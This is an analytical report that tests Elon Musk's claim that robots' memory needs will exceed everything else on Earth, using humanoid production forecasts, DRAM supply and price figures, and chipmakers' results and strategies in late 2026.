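Durability decides whether those jobs pay. One of Musk's conditions for selling Optimus is that it does not wear out after a month of use. He told shareholders that its manufacturing cost was approaching the expected cost of the Cybercab, Tesla's driverless taxi, which sells from $29,990. Taking $30,000 as the price of a robot that works day and night, the purchase cost per hour depends heavily on its lifetime:

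| Working life | Hours | Purchase cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 730 | $41 |
| One year | 8,760 | $3.40 |
| Five years | 43,800 | $0.70 |

This leaves out repairs, electricity, software and human supervision, and Tesla has not announced a price. Still, Optimus would cost more than many factory workers if it lasted only a month, and could cost much less than them if it lasted a year. If Tesla's cost estimate is right, short lifetimes may be a bigger obstacle than high prices.

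### Useful work

A robot also has to do the job with little help. The Optimus robots in Tesla's factories cannot yet handle general tasks, according to The Information. Tesla gets training data for its cars from customers' driving, but it lacks an equivalent source for its robots. It therefore plans an "Optimus Academy", where 10,000 to 20,000 robots will practise tasks in addition to training in simulation. At 500 robots a week, Tesla would need 20 to 40 weeks to build them.

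The academy could make the early production figures misleading. A rise to 1,000 robots a week would show that Tesla can manufacture them, but not that anyone wants to buy them. Sales to other companies, especially repeat orders, would be better evidence of demand.

China has more customers, but the evidence about what its robots do is mixed. The Committee of 100's report says that the industry has moved from small trials to routine large-scale use. 廖's article, published a day later, describes leading companies using robots on trial factory lines. Both descriptions could be accurate for different buyers, but shipment figures alone cannot show how many robots replace human labour and how many are used for research or exhibitions.

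Musk says that no competitor is close to Tesla. Lambert thinks that the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Boston Dynamics, an American robot maker owned by Hyundai, are at least as far along. Musk says that humanoid demonstrations often run scripted routines that would fail elsewhere, and this criticism applies to Optimus until Tesla shows otherwise. In October he promised a video of unprogrammed tasks within a month or two.

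### Forecasts from 2030 to 2050

Long-range forecasts depend on guesses about how soon companies will solve these problems. Some forecasts give the number of robots built or sold in a year, while others give the total number in use, which can be many times larger.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Year | Number of humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2024 | 2030 | 250,000 sold that year |
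| Counterpoint (implied) | October 2026 | 2030 | 551,000 built that year |
| Goldman Sachs | 2024 | 2035 | 1.4 million sold that year |
| Morgan Stanley | 2025 | 2050 | About 1 billion in use |
| Musk | October 2024 | 2040 | At least 10 billion in use |

Goldman Sachs forecast that 250,000 humanoids would be sold in 2030, and assumed that almost all of them would work in industry. That forecast now looks low, because sales nearly quadrupled in the past year and would have to grow by only 46% a year from 55,000 in 2026 to reach it. Counterpoint's forecast for 2030 requires growth of 78% a year. Tesla's Fremont line alone would exceed Counterpoint's world total if it reached full capacity by 2030, so Tesla is unlikely to meet its target if Counterpoint is right.

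Morgan Stanley expected slow adoption until the mid-2030s and much faster growth after that, with about 90% of the robots in industrial and commercial use. If a humanoid lasts ten years, keeping the billion robots forecast for 2050 in use would require building 100 million new ones a year, slightly more than the number of motor vehicles the world makes now.

Musk predicts far more robots. At a conference in Riyadh in October 2024, he said that humanoids would probably outnumber people by 2040 and would cost $20,000 to $25,000 each. In Davos in January 2026, he again predicted more robots than people. Starting from 55,000 robots in 2026, annual production would have to grow by about 130% a year for 14 years to bring the total to ten billion by the end of 2040. At that rate, companies would build more than five billion of them in 2040 alone. The industry grew by more than 130% in the year to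 June 2026, but it started from a few thousand robots.

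## Musk's claim of 26 October 2026 and what it would take

Musk's claim about memory builds on his predictions of billions of robots. On 26 October 2026 the X account @wallstengine posted Counterpoint's forecast that humanoids' demand for DRAM would grow twentyfold by 2030, according to 董's *人形机器人存储需求5年增加20倍*. Musk made his claim in a short reply the same day, which the Colombian magazine Semana's *Elon Musk anticipa lo que sucederá con los robots humanoides* (2026) reproduces in English.

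Musk began with "Silly analysis" and then wrote, "Robot RAM needs will exceed everything else on Earth". His reason was that "you need the robots to be on physical substates in order to shape atoms" ("substates" is presumably a slip for "substrates"). He added that the needs of "super intelligence" would "vastly exceed that", but that "~100% of SI will be deep space compute", and ended with "Obviously."

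A computer in a data centre can write a report, but physical work such as lifting a box requires a machine where the objects are. Musk expects that machine to carry its own memory. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, could run anywhere, and he expects it to run in space.

The post gives no date, no number of robots and no amount of memory per robot. Some news reports added details. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Robot RAM Needs 'Will Exceed Everything Else on Earth'* (2026) softened the prediction by saying it could happen "one day". Shanghai Securities News's *马斯克最新预测* (2026) attributes to Musk an explanation that robots use low-power DRAM instead of HBM, which does not appear in his post. 快科技 attributes the same point to a market analyst.

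Reports also differ on what Musk was calling silly. 董 and Semana describe a reply to a post about Counterpoint's forecast. Shanghai Securities News describes a reply to a user who compared that forecast with world output. The user calculated that 550,000 robots a year would need 21.5 PB of DRAM and that twenty times as many would need 430 PB, while the industry would make about 48 EB in 2026. Even the larger figure is 0.9% of output. Both accounts could be right if one post contained the forecast and the comparison. If Musk saw the comparison, he dismissed it without disputing any of its numbers.

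Musk runs Tesla, which hopes to sell the robots, and SpaceX, which hopes to launch the data centres, so each half of the post predicts enormous demand for something one of his companies plans to supply. He is also a large buyer of memory and would benefit if chipmakers believed him and built more factories. In March he said Tesla's suppliers, including Micron, could not meet all of Tesla's needs, as Fortune (2026) reported.

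### What "everything else on Earth" could mean

STAR Market Daily's *马斯克：机器人内存需求将超越地球上其他所有设备的总和* (2026) reports the claim as more memory than all other devices on Earth combined. Semana and IBTimes UK take it to mean more than any other single use, which would be easier to achieve. If servers were the largest use and took half of all DRAM, robots would have to exceed only that half. The calculations below use the combined total because it is the more natural reading of "everything else".

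"Needs" is also ambiguous. It could mean the memory that robot makers buy in a year, the memory inside all the robots at work, or robots' share of chipmakers' factory capacity or revenue. The table compares these measures for 2026, assuming that each robot has 96 GB, the amount Tesla now plans for AI5.

| Measure | Everything else in 2026 | Robots needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM bought in a year | 40 EB | 417 million built a year |
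| Factory capacity | Enough for up to 45 EB of ordinary DRAM | 469 million built a year |
| DRAM revenue | About $637 billion | 437 million built a year |
| DRAM in working devices | Roughly 144 EB | 1.5 billion in use |

The capacity row adds as much as 5 EB for the extra factory capacity that HBM and GDDR7 take, based on the analysis that TrendForce relayed. The revenue row uses the average price in the third quarter of 2026, $15.20 per gigabyte. The last row, which is the roughest, assumes that devices last five years and that DRAM output grew 20% a year over that time.

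Measuring by purchases, capacity or revenue therefore gives similar answers. The claim could be easier to meet if measured by installed memory, because a robot may last longer than a phone. If robots lasted ten years, makers would have to build only 150 million a year to keep 1.5 billion in use.

Musk wrote "robot", not "humanoid", although he was answering a forecast about humanoids. If "robot" included self-driving cars, his claim would be much easier to meet. The world makes more than 90 million motor vehicles a year. If each had the 200 GB of memory that Micron expects in highly automated cars, they would need at least 18 EB, almost half of the lower estimate for 2026 output.

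### Data centres in space

The claim covers only memory on Earth, so it would exclude memory in space. AI data centres are now the main source of pressure on memory supply, and Musk expects nearly all the computing for superintelligence to take place in space. If half of the 40 EB went into space, robots would have to match only 20 EB. At 96 GB each, that would take 208 million robots a year, which is still 200 times what Tesla has designed its Fremont line to build.

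But at least until someone builds chip factories in space, SpaceX would have to compete with robot makers for memory chips made on Earth. Musk also says that superintelligence will need far more memory than robots, so even in his own account robot makers would not be the chipmakers' biggest customers. The qualification "on Earth" therefore helps his claim mainly if it is about where memory is installed, rather than who buys the world's output.

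Computing in space had hardly begun by early 2026. Fortune reported in February that SpaceX had launched a test satellite the previous November. Musk estimated that the full plan would take about 10,000 launches a year, or one every 53 minutes. SpaceX's record for a year was 165 orbital launches, set in 2025, so it would have to launch about 60 times as often. Musk thought 20 to 30 of its large Starship rockets could do this. Each would have to fly 333 to 500 times a year, or roughly once a day.

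Musk was speaking on the podcast Cheeky Pint, where the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel objected that energy makes up only 10 to 15% of the total cost of owning a data centre. Most of the rest is GPUs, which cost the same wherever they run, so even free solar power would save at most 15%, before launch costs. Musk answered, in quotations collected by StationLM, that power will limit AI on Earth, while chips will limit it in space. If he is right about power, a company might pay more to compute in space because it could not expand on the ground. He expected space to become the better location within 30 to 36 months, or between August 2028 and February 2029.

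The Paper's *马斯克：未来机器人对内存的需求将远超地球上的一切* (2026) lists further obstacles, including heat, maintenance and communication delays. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it from large panels.

The delays support part of Musk's argument. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so a robot relying on a computer there would wait at least 2.6 seconds for each decision. A superintelligence in deep space could plan a robot's week but could not control its movements quickly enough to catch a falling cup.

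### How many robots a year

The number of robots needed to match all other yearly demand is the world's DRAM output divided by the memory in one robot. At 96 GB each, 40 EB (40 billion GB) is enough for 417 million robots. The table also gives results for 50 EB, the upper end of the earlier estimate for 2026.

| Memory per robot | Robots a year to match 40 EB | Robots a year to match 50 EB |
|---|---|---|
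| 39 GB (Counterpoint's average for 2030) | 1.03 billion | 1.28 billion |
| 96 GB (AI5) | 417 million | 521 million |
| 144 GB (AI6) | 278 million | 347 million |
| 200 GB (Micron) | 200 million | 250 million |

This memory would come on top of existing output. Humanoids use only about 1 PB in 2026 by Counterpoint's estimate, so practically all of the 40 EB goes to other buyers, and chipmakers would have to double production to supply both. Robots could also overtake everything else by taking memory from other buyers. If output stayed at 40 EB, robots would need just over half of it, enough for about 208 million robots at 96 GB each, and the makers of phones, PCs and servers would get about half of what they buy now.

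Tesla plans to build 20,000 robots a week, or 1.04 million a year. At 96 GB each, they would need 0.1 EB of memory, about 0.25% of the 40 EB. Reaching 40 EB would take 417 million robots a year, which is 38 times the combined planned capacity of Tesla's lines in Fremont and Texas and more than four times the number of motor vehicles the world makes annually. Humanoid production would have to grow to at least 4,000 times its 2026 level.

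The cost would be very high but conceivable. At $20,000 each, the lower end of Musk's predicted price range, 417 million robots would cost $8.3 trillion a year, or about 7% of the world's economic output. Buyers would pay that only if the robots did a large share of the world's physical work.

Other demand will probably keep growing in the meantime. If it grew by 20% a year for ten years from 40 EB, it would reach about 248 EB in 2036, and matching it would take 2.6 billion robots a year at 96 GB. The result depends heavily on the growth rate:

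| Growth of other demand | Other demand in 2036 | Robots a year at 96 GB | Robots a year at 200 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 EB | 417 million | 200 million |
| 10% a year | 104 EB | 1.1 billion | 519 million |
| 15% a year | 162 EB | 1.7 billion | 809 million |
| 20% a year | 248 EB | 2.6 billion | 1.2 billion |
| 25% a year | 373 EB | 3.9 billion | 1.9 billion |

A rate of 20% is between the 10 to 15% used for the 40 EB figure and Micron's roughly 25% for 2026, but nobody knows how much memory AI will use in ten years.

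Memory per robot may grow too. If it rose by 20% a year from 96 GB, it would reach 594 GB in 2036, and 417 million robots a year would still be enough. From Counterpoint's average of 19 GB, the same growth would give 118 GB in 2036, and it would take 2.1 billion robots a year.

Making this much memory would be difficult but perhaps not impossible, and easier than making the robots. To supply 248 EB for robots and another 248 EB for everyone else, chipmakers would have to raise output by 29% a year for ten years. That is only a little faster than the growth Micron expected for 2026, but keeping it up for a decade would take many new factories.

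### Ten billion robots

Another calculation, from about 1 October, estimates the total memory installed in robots. The X user @DirtyTesLa started from Musk's view that robots will outnumber people and assumed ten billion robots, each with the 200 GB that Micron had just predicted. Together they would hold 2 trillion GB, or 2,000 EB. The user put world DRAM production at about 45 billion GB a year, so the robots would take 44 years of output. IT之家 reported that Musk reposted the calculation when he announced Tesla's memory cuts. He had therefore seen such arithmetic more than three weeks before he wrote that robots would need more memory than everything else.

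Such a world is 44 years away at the present rate of production, but other devices will also have more memory by then, so robots would not necessarily hold more than everything else. If other demand grew by 20% a year until 2040, it would reach 514 EB that year, and devices bought in the previous five years would hold about 1,840 EB. Ten billion robots with 200 GB each would hold slightly more than that. With 96 GB each, they would hold 960 EB, about half as much.

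Musk has also made larger and smaller forecasts. In an interview quoted in TweakTown's *Elon Musk on Optimus robots*, he guessed that there would be three to five robots for every person, or 20 to 30 billion. At 200 GB each, 30 billion robots would need 133 years of memory output at 45 EB a year. On 1 September 2026, he told a G20 meeting that there would be "well over a billion humanoid robots" in ten years (Gomez, 2026, *Elon Musk says robots could outnumber humans*).

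The table estimates when Musk's claim about memory would come true if his dated forecasts of the number of robots were right. It assumes that production grows at a steady rate from 55,000 robots in 2026, that no robot wears out, and that other demand for memory again grows by 20% a year.

| Musk's forecast | Robots built in the final year | Their DRAM at 96 GB each | Their DRAM at 200 GB each | Other demand that year |
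|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion in use by 2036 | About 610 million | 58 EB | 122 EB | 248 EB |
| 10 billion in use by 2040 | About 5.6 billion | 539 EB | 1,122 EB | 514 EB |

One billion robots by 2036 would not make the claim true, even at Micron's figure of 200 GB per robot, but "well over" a billion might. Reaching two billion by 2036 would require building about 1.3 billion robots that year. At 200 GB each, those robots would need 254 EB, just above the threshold, but at 96 GB they would need only 122 EB. Ten billion robots by 2040 would make the claim true for yearly purchases with either amount of memory, though only narrowly at 96 GB.

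Musk's claim about memory therefore depends mostly on the number of robots. It would probably hold if there were ten billion by 2040. It would not hold under Morgan Stanley's forecast of one billion in 2050, which implies roughly 100 million new robots a year. At 200 GB each, those would need only 20 EB.

### The case for Musk's view

Musk set no deadline, and his view is most plausible over several decades. If robots can do paid work, a company could keep buying them for as long as each one earned more than it cost, whereas a person has a use for only so many phones and PCs. Musk told the G20 meeting that a robot could eventually be considerably more productive than a person. A robot with 96 GB has as much memory as six average PCs, so robots could hold more memory than all of people's other devices without outnumbering them.

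The best answer to doubts about production is that robots could build robots. StationLM quotes Musk calling Optimus "the infinite money glitch" for this reason. Every factory he needs, whether it makes gears or memory chips, takes human labour to build and run. If robots could do most of that work, each generation would make the next one cheaper, and production might keep growing at rates that no industry with human workers has sustained. Going from 100,000 robots a year to 400 million takes about 12 doublings, or 12 years at one doubling a year. Humanoid shipments have recently grown faster than that.

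There is also a technical argument for putting memory in every robot. SemiAnalysis points out that a slow robot, unlike a slow chatbot, may act after its surroundings have changed, so some computing has to stay on board however cheap data centres become. And 96 GB of DRAM costs about $1,460, only 7% of the price of a $20,000 robot. If the robot does valuable work, its maker can afford to outbid makers of cheap phones for memory.

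This argument depends on robots that can do most physical jobs without help, and in late 2026 no company had publicly shown one. But progress in AI could change that faster than progress in factories could. A forecast that ends in 2030, like Counterpoint's, would miss most of the growth Musk has in mind.

### The case against it

Musk's reason does not establish his conclusion. A robot must be present to shape atoms, so it needs motors, sensors and fast control on board, but not necessarily a lot of memory. Figure's two fastest networks take up only 180 MB, and robots could share the slower models on a nearby server. Phones and cars also have to be where their users are, so the need for physical presence cannot show that robots will require more memory than phones and cars do.

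Musk also said that Tesla's October memory cuts would hardly affect Optimus, which further weakens his claim. If he is right, the need for more memory must come from software that does not exist yet.

Roboticists have questioned whether people will want so many humanoids. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner company iRobot and has built robots for three decades, calls Musk's vision of humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*). RJ Scaringe, who heads the carmaker Rivian and chairs a company that builds factory robots without legs, objects to the human shape. He explained in KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* that every joint needs its own motor and gearbox, and that a robot on a flat factory floor does not need legs.

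Scaringe is a competitor, and his point matters more for Tesla's sales than for memory demand. A robot on wheels still needs an AI model to recognise objects and move its arms, so it may need nearly as much DRAM as one with legs. If cheaper designs sold better than humanoids, Musk could be wrong about how much memory humanoids will need, but his claim would be closer to right if it covered all robots.

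Moravec's paradox affects both designs. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers can match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they can match a one-year-old at walking and grasping. Wheels avoid the difficulty of walking, but most useful work still requires grasping.

Even optimistic market forecasts fall far short of what Musk's claim requires. On 3 December he predicted at least one robot in every American home. The United States has about 130 million households, and one AI5 robot for each would need 12.5 EB of memory, less than four months of the world's DRAM output in 2026. KSL also reports that Morgan Stanley expects a humanoid market of $5 trillion by 2050. Spending all of that in one year on robots at $25,000 each would buy 200 million. At 200 GB each, they would need as much memory as the world's DRAM output in 2026, but probably less than its output in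 2050.

Barclays expects the humanoid robot market to reach $200 billion by 2035. Chipmakers earned almost that much from DRAM in the third quarter of 2026 alone. On Barclays' forecast, even if memory made up the whole price of a robot, robots could not overtake other buyers of memory by 2035 unless DRAM revenue first fell by about two-thirds.

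## What chipmakers could gain, October to December 2026

Within about a day of Musk's post, Shay Boloor, chief market strategist at the stock research firm Futurum Equities, worked out what Tesla's plans could mean for memory makers. He assumed that Tesla would reach its target of ten million Optimus robots a year and put 72 GB of memory in each. That comes to 720 million GB a year, as 快科技 reported. Boloor thought the market for Micron and SK Hynix could become much larger as AI spreads from data centres into machines.

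The multiplication is right, but the 72 GB figure was more than three weeks out of date. Musk had replaced it with 96 GB on 2 October, which raises the total to 960 PB. IBTimes UK was right to call the scenario hypothetical. Ten million robots is the long-term planned capacity of Tesla's Texas factory, and about 18 times the worldwide number that Counterpoint's forecast implies for 2030.

The total of 720 PB is 1.4% to 1.8% of world DRAM output in 2026, which is estimated at 40 to 50 EB. 快科技 nevertheless concluded that hundreds of petabytes for Optimus would strain the memory market far more than AI data centres do now, although the same article puts world output at about 45 EB, which would make the share 1.6%. AI is projected to use 3 EB of fast memory alone in 2026, about four times the 720 PB total.

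### What the memory would be worth

At $10 per gigabyte, 720 PB is worth $7.2 billion and 960 PB is worth $9.6 billion. Makers and large customers negotiate LPDDR contract prices privately, so the best public guide is Counterpoint's third-quarter average for all DRAM, $15.20 per gigabyte. The table shows what the memory for ten million robots a year would be worth at that price and at $2 per gigabyte, roughly what DRAM used to cost.

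| Memory per robot | Total for ten million robots | Share of 2026 output | Value at $15.20 per GB | Value at $2 per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 GB (Boloor) | 720 PB | 1.4–1.8% | $10.9bn | $1.4bn |
| 96 GB (AI5) | 960 PB | 1.9–2.4% | $14.6bn | $1.9bn |
| 144 GB (AI6) | 1,440 PB | 2.9–3.6% | $21.9bn | $2.9bn |
| 200 GB (Micron) | 2,000 PB | 4–5% | $30.4bn | $4.0bn |

Micron's DRAM revenue in the third quarter was about $39.7 billion, according to TrendForce's figures, or $159 billion at an annual rate. If Micron supplied all the memory for ten million robots with 96 GB each, its DRAM revenue would rise by 9%. If it supplied only its present share of the market, its DRAM revenue would rise by 1.9%. The $14.6 billion that chipmakers would receive for all this memory is 1.7% of the industry's memory revenue that Gartner expected for 2026 and 1.4% of what it expected for 2027.

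These sums are large for a new market but small for the memory industry at 2026 prices, and they depend on Tesla building ten million robots. The 21.5 PB of memory that Counterpoint forecasts for all the world's humanoids in 2030 would be worth about $330 million, less than Micron earned from DRAM on an average day in the third quarter.

The price of DRAM matters as much as the number of robots. Micron's production costs in mid-2026 were about 15% of its prices, or probably around $2 per gigabyte. If DRAM fell back to its old price, ten million robots would bring in less than $2 billion and hardly any profit. Boloor's calculation also leaves out flash storage, although Micron expects humanoids to need terabytes of it.

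### Why LPDDR, and which makers it favours

It was Boloor who made the point that robots use LPDDR instead of HBM, which Shanghai Securities News credited to Musk.

Battery life and cost are both reasons for the choice. HBM is worth its price in a data centre because one chip can serve many users at once and the high bandwidth keeps it busy, whereas a robot's computer serves only one robot. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives TrendForce's price range for HBM4 in 2027 as $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. At those prices, 96 GB would cost between $2,300 and $4,200, compared with about $1,460 at the average DRAM price. HBM would ease the bandwidth shortage that slows large robot models, but Tesla seems able to get well over 1,000 GB per second from LPDDR in AI5.

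董, citing a Yahoo Finance report, writes instead that Micron's managers linked robots to the company's HBM and other data-centre products and said it would not need to develop new ones. This is hard to reconcile with *Micron develops robot memory as Samsung, SK Hynix target physical AI* (Hsiao, 2026), which reports that Micron is developing a memory architecture for humanoids. 董's account may be partly right, since AI servers now use LPDDR too and the same factories can supply both. But it would mislead an investor who expected robots to increase HBM sales.

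SK Hynix leads the market for HBM, whereas all three large makers have long experience with LPDDR, so demand from robots would help SK Hynix's HBM business less than demand from AI data centres does. Boloor named Micron and SK Hynix as the likely winners and left out Samsung, the largest DRAM maker. Musk, by contrast, named Samsung, Micron and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC as critical partners for Optimus on Tesla's July earnings call, according to Chen (2026), in *Tesla names TSMC, Samsung, Micron as key partners for Optimus robot scale-up*. Samsung also manufactures processors for other companies, so Musk's mention of it does not prove that it will supply the memory.

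China's CXMT could also gain. TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026) cites a report that the company has begun mass-producing LPDDR6. Chinese companies build nearly all the world's humanoids and buy most of their parts in China. But a robot maker that uses Nvidia's Jetson modules gets the memory Nvidia has chosen, so CXMT's chances depend partly on whether Chinese robot makers switch to Chinese computers.

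### What the chipmakers are doing

SK Hynix published its third-quarter results on 28 October, two days after Musk's post. It made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won, as Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. That is an operating margin of 80%. At the same margin, the memory for ten million robots with 96 GB each would earn the whole industry an operating profit of $11.7 billion a year, less than a fifth of what SK Hynix earned in that quarter.

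SK Hynix also forecast that the memory shortage would last through 2030, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. It expects AI for businesses and consumers to lead demand in the short term, and physical AI such as self-driving cars and robots to drive it in the medium to long term, according to 杨 (2026), in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*. TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'. Memory crisis could last until 2030* presents robots as a further drain on supply after 2030, but SK Hynix's "medium to long term" is less specific about timing.

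SK Hynix's main robot project is its work with Nvidia. On 8 June, the two companies announced a long-term partnership to develop memory for Jetson Thor. Kwon reports that the partnership also covers the Vera Rubin AI systems, the Vera CPU and RTX Spark, a platform for AI PCs. Because it serves several markets, SK Hynix does not have to risk much on robots. If humanoids sell slowly, the company can still apply most of what it learns about low-power memory to servers and PCs.

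Samsung's plans are broader because it makes more kinds of product. On its 30 July earnings call, it said it was developing a package of robot chips that would include low-power memory, image sensors and contract manufacturing of processors. Also in July, it set up a robot business office, reporting directly to Roh Tae-moon, the head of its consumer devices division, to speed up its own work on humanoids. Samsung could therefore sell memory to other robot makers while competing with them.

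Samsung also wants to adapt the removable solid-state drives it developed for cars. The Korea Daily reports that the company hopes to make them the standard storage for robots within five years. A removable drive would let an owner add flash but not DRAM.

For now, robots contribute nothing measurable to these companies' revenue. 董 notes that demand from humanoids is part of Micron's strategy but does not yet show up in its accounts. Micron expected revenue of about $61.5 billion from all its products in the quarter after its September results. At Samsung, chips earned 106.5 trillion of the 107.4 trillion won in third-quarter operating profit, and the company credited demand for AI infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026).

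### Share prices and later forecasts

Memory and storage shares rose in US trading on 27 October, but Musk's post probably had little to do with it. When Shanghai Securities News published its report, the hard disk makers Western Digital and Seagate were up more than 7% and nearly 6%, and SanDisk, which makes flash, was up more than 3%. SK Hynix and Micron, which had the most to gain from Musk's claim about RAM, were up just over 1%.

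SK Hynix's shares closed 10.89% higher in Seoul the next day, but the company also reported record results that day, and South Korea's main share index rose by more than 6%. On the earnings call, managers said that the company had effectively sold out of DRAM and HBM until 2029 and that customers wanted more than twice as much as it could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Those statements explain the rise better than Musk's claim about robots does.

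Analysts became more cautious about memory in November. On the 18th, TrendForce forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would rise by 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026, but by only 0–5% in each of the last two quarters of 2027. Its quarterly ranges imply that prices will be 8–31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026.

A week later TrendForce lowered its 2027 revenue forecasts to $1,153 billion for DRAM and $419 billion for NAND, as IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reports. The DRAM forecast is still 69% above 2026 revenue, which implies about $680 billion for 2026. Most of the growth comes from prices that buyers will already be paying by the end of 2026. If every quarter of 2027 only matched the implied fourth quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue for the year would be about $950 billion. TrendForce expects NAND supply to exceed demand in 2027 and prices to fall.

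On 27 November TrendForce went further and forecast that DRAM contract prices would start to fall in the first quarter of 2028, or in the last quarter of 2027 if demand is weak. すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) gives the reasons. Some Chinese cloud companies have cut their planned server memory purchases for 2027 outside their long-term contracts. North American companies quickly took up that memory, but suppliers worry about US export controls, the pace of data-centre construction and Nvidia's financial support for smaller cloud companies. Meanwhile, DRAM supply should keep growing strongly until 2028.

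Goldman Sachs took a similar view. According to a headline in 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026), the bank sharply cut its share price targets for Samsung and SK Hynix in late November, although it thought 2027 could be the tightest year for DRAM supply in 15 years.

TrendForce's forecast conflicts with SK Hynix's prediction of a shortage through 2030. SK Hynix knows its own orders best, but it also has more at stake than TrendForce. TrendForce's view may change again, since as recently as July it expected prices to keep rising through 2027.

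### While memory is scarce

As long as chipmakers sell all the memory they can produce, robots cannot add much to the volume they sell, because any memory that goes into a robot is unavailable to another customer. Chipmakers gain because the added demand raises the price for all buyers.

A small new market could be worth more to chipmakers than its own orders, because it could raise the price that all buyers pay. If world output stayed at 40 EB and robot makers suddenly wanted 960 PB of it, other buyers would have to give up 2.4% of the total. If they buy 1% less for every 3% rise in price, the price would have to rise by about 7%. On revenue of $680 billion, that would bring chipmakers almost $50 billion more, about three times what the robot makers themselves would pay. The assumption about how buyers respond is only illustrative, and robot production would grow over several years, which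 would give chipmakers time to expand.

Makers of cheap phones would be among the first to give up memory, because their phones use LPDDR, as robots do, and they have little room to raise prices. Counterpoint found that memory made up 54% of the cost of parts in a low-end smartphone in the third quarter of 2026, up from 20% a year earlier, as 황 (2026) reports in *메모리값 급등에 저가폰 부품원가 비중 54%⋯1년 새 2.7배 ↑*. Ten million robots with 96 GB each would use as much memory as 240 million phones with 4 GB each.

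Smartphone makers are already losing out to data centres for memory. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that TrendForce expected their supply to stay tight in the fourth quarter even though they were building fewer phones. Some have turned to reballed memory, chips taken from used devices and fitted with new solder. Evertiq's *High DRAM prices push smartphone makers towards reballed memory* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects it to account for 3 to 4% of the smartphone market in 2026 and perhaps 7 to 9% in 2027.

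Robot makers could end up in the same position as phone makers. Counterpoint expects the price of mobile DRAM to stay flat in the fourth quarter of 2026, then jump in the first quarter of 2027. Cloud companies earn money from each gigabyte immediately, while many robot companies are still trying to make their robots work.

### If AI demand slows

Robots would be more valuable to chipmakers after the shortage, when new factories need customers. TechSpot made this argument after Micron's September call, suggesting that robots could keep RAM prices high even if the AI boom ended. The logic is sound, but it would take a very large number of robots to make up for lost AI orders. If AI companies cut their orders by 4 EB, a tenth of the world's 2026 output, replacing them would take about 42 million robots a year at 96 GB each, four times as many as in Boloor's scenario.

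The timing is also poor for chipmakers. TrendForce expects memory prices to fall in 2028, just as several new factories start adding to supply, and Tesla does not expect large-scale production of Optimus until around the end of 2027. Even if Tesla's Fremont line ran at full capacity throughout 2028, it would make a million robots, which at 96 GB each would use only about 0.1 EB. That is about 1% of the growth in DRAM demand that SK Hynix expects in 2027, which is around 25%, or 10 EB on a base of 40 EB.

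Lee Soo-rim, an analyst at DS Investment & Securities, is more hopeful and thinks a fast-growing humanoid industry could free memory makers from their cycle of booms and busts, The Korea Daily reports. But the busts have happened even though demand for memory has grown for decades, as PCs, phones and then cloud computing spread. They come from the delay between deciding to build a factory and selling its output. A new source of demand does not remove that delay and may encourage makers to build too much.

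Chipmakers argue that this time is different because customers have signed contracts. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, largely agrees, though only "for now". SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company says it has sold out until 2029, but that includes orders it is still negotiating. The Chinese cloud companies' cuts show how quickly purchases without a contract can disappear, although other buyers stepped in on this occasion.

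SK Hynix's managers also say that more factories may not increase supply, since advanced memory takes more production capacity per gigabyte and each new generation of finer circuits adds less supply. That would make a glut less likely. But chipmakers gave good reasons for expanding in earlier booms too. Cutress (2026), in *Q&A with Micron’s VP and GM of Memory*, is more inclined to believe that AI has changed the industry's economics.

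Robots alone are unlikely to cause the next glut. If chipmakers prepared for ten million robots with 200 GB each in 2030, and Tesla built only one million with 96 GB each, about 1.9 EB of capacity would have no buyer. That would be roughly 2% of world output that year if output grows by 20% a year. A fall in orders from AI data centres could leave far more unsold. Gartner expects those data centres to account for more than 53% of all chip revenue by 2030, up from 36.5% in 2026.
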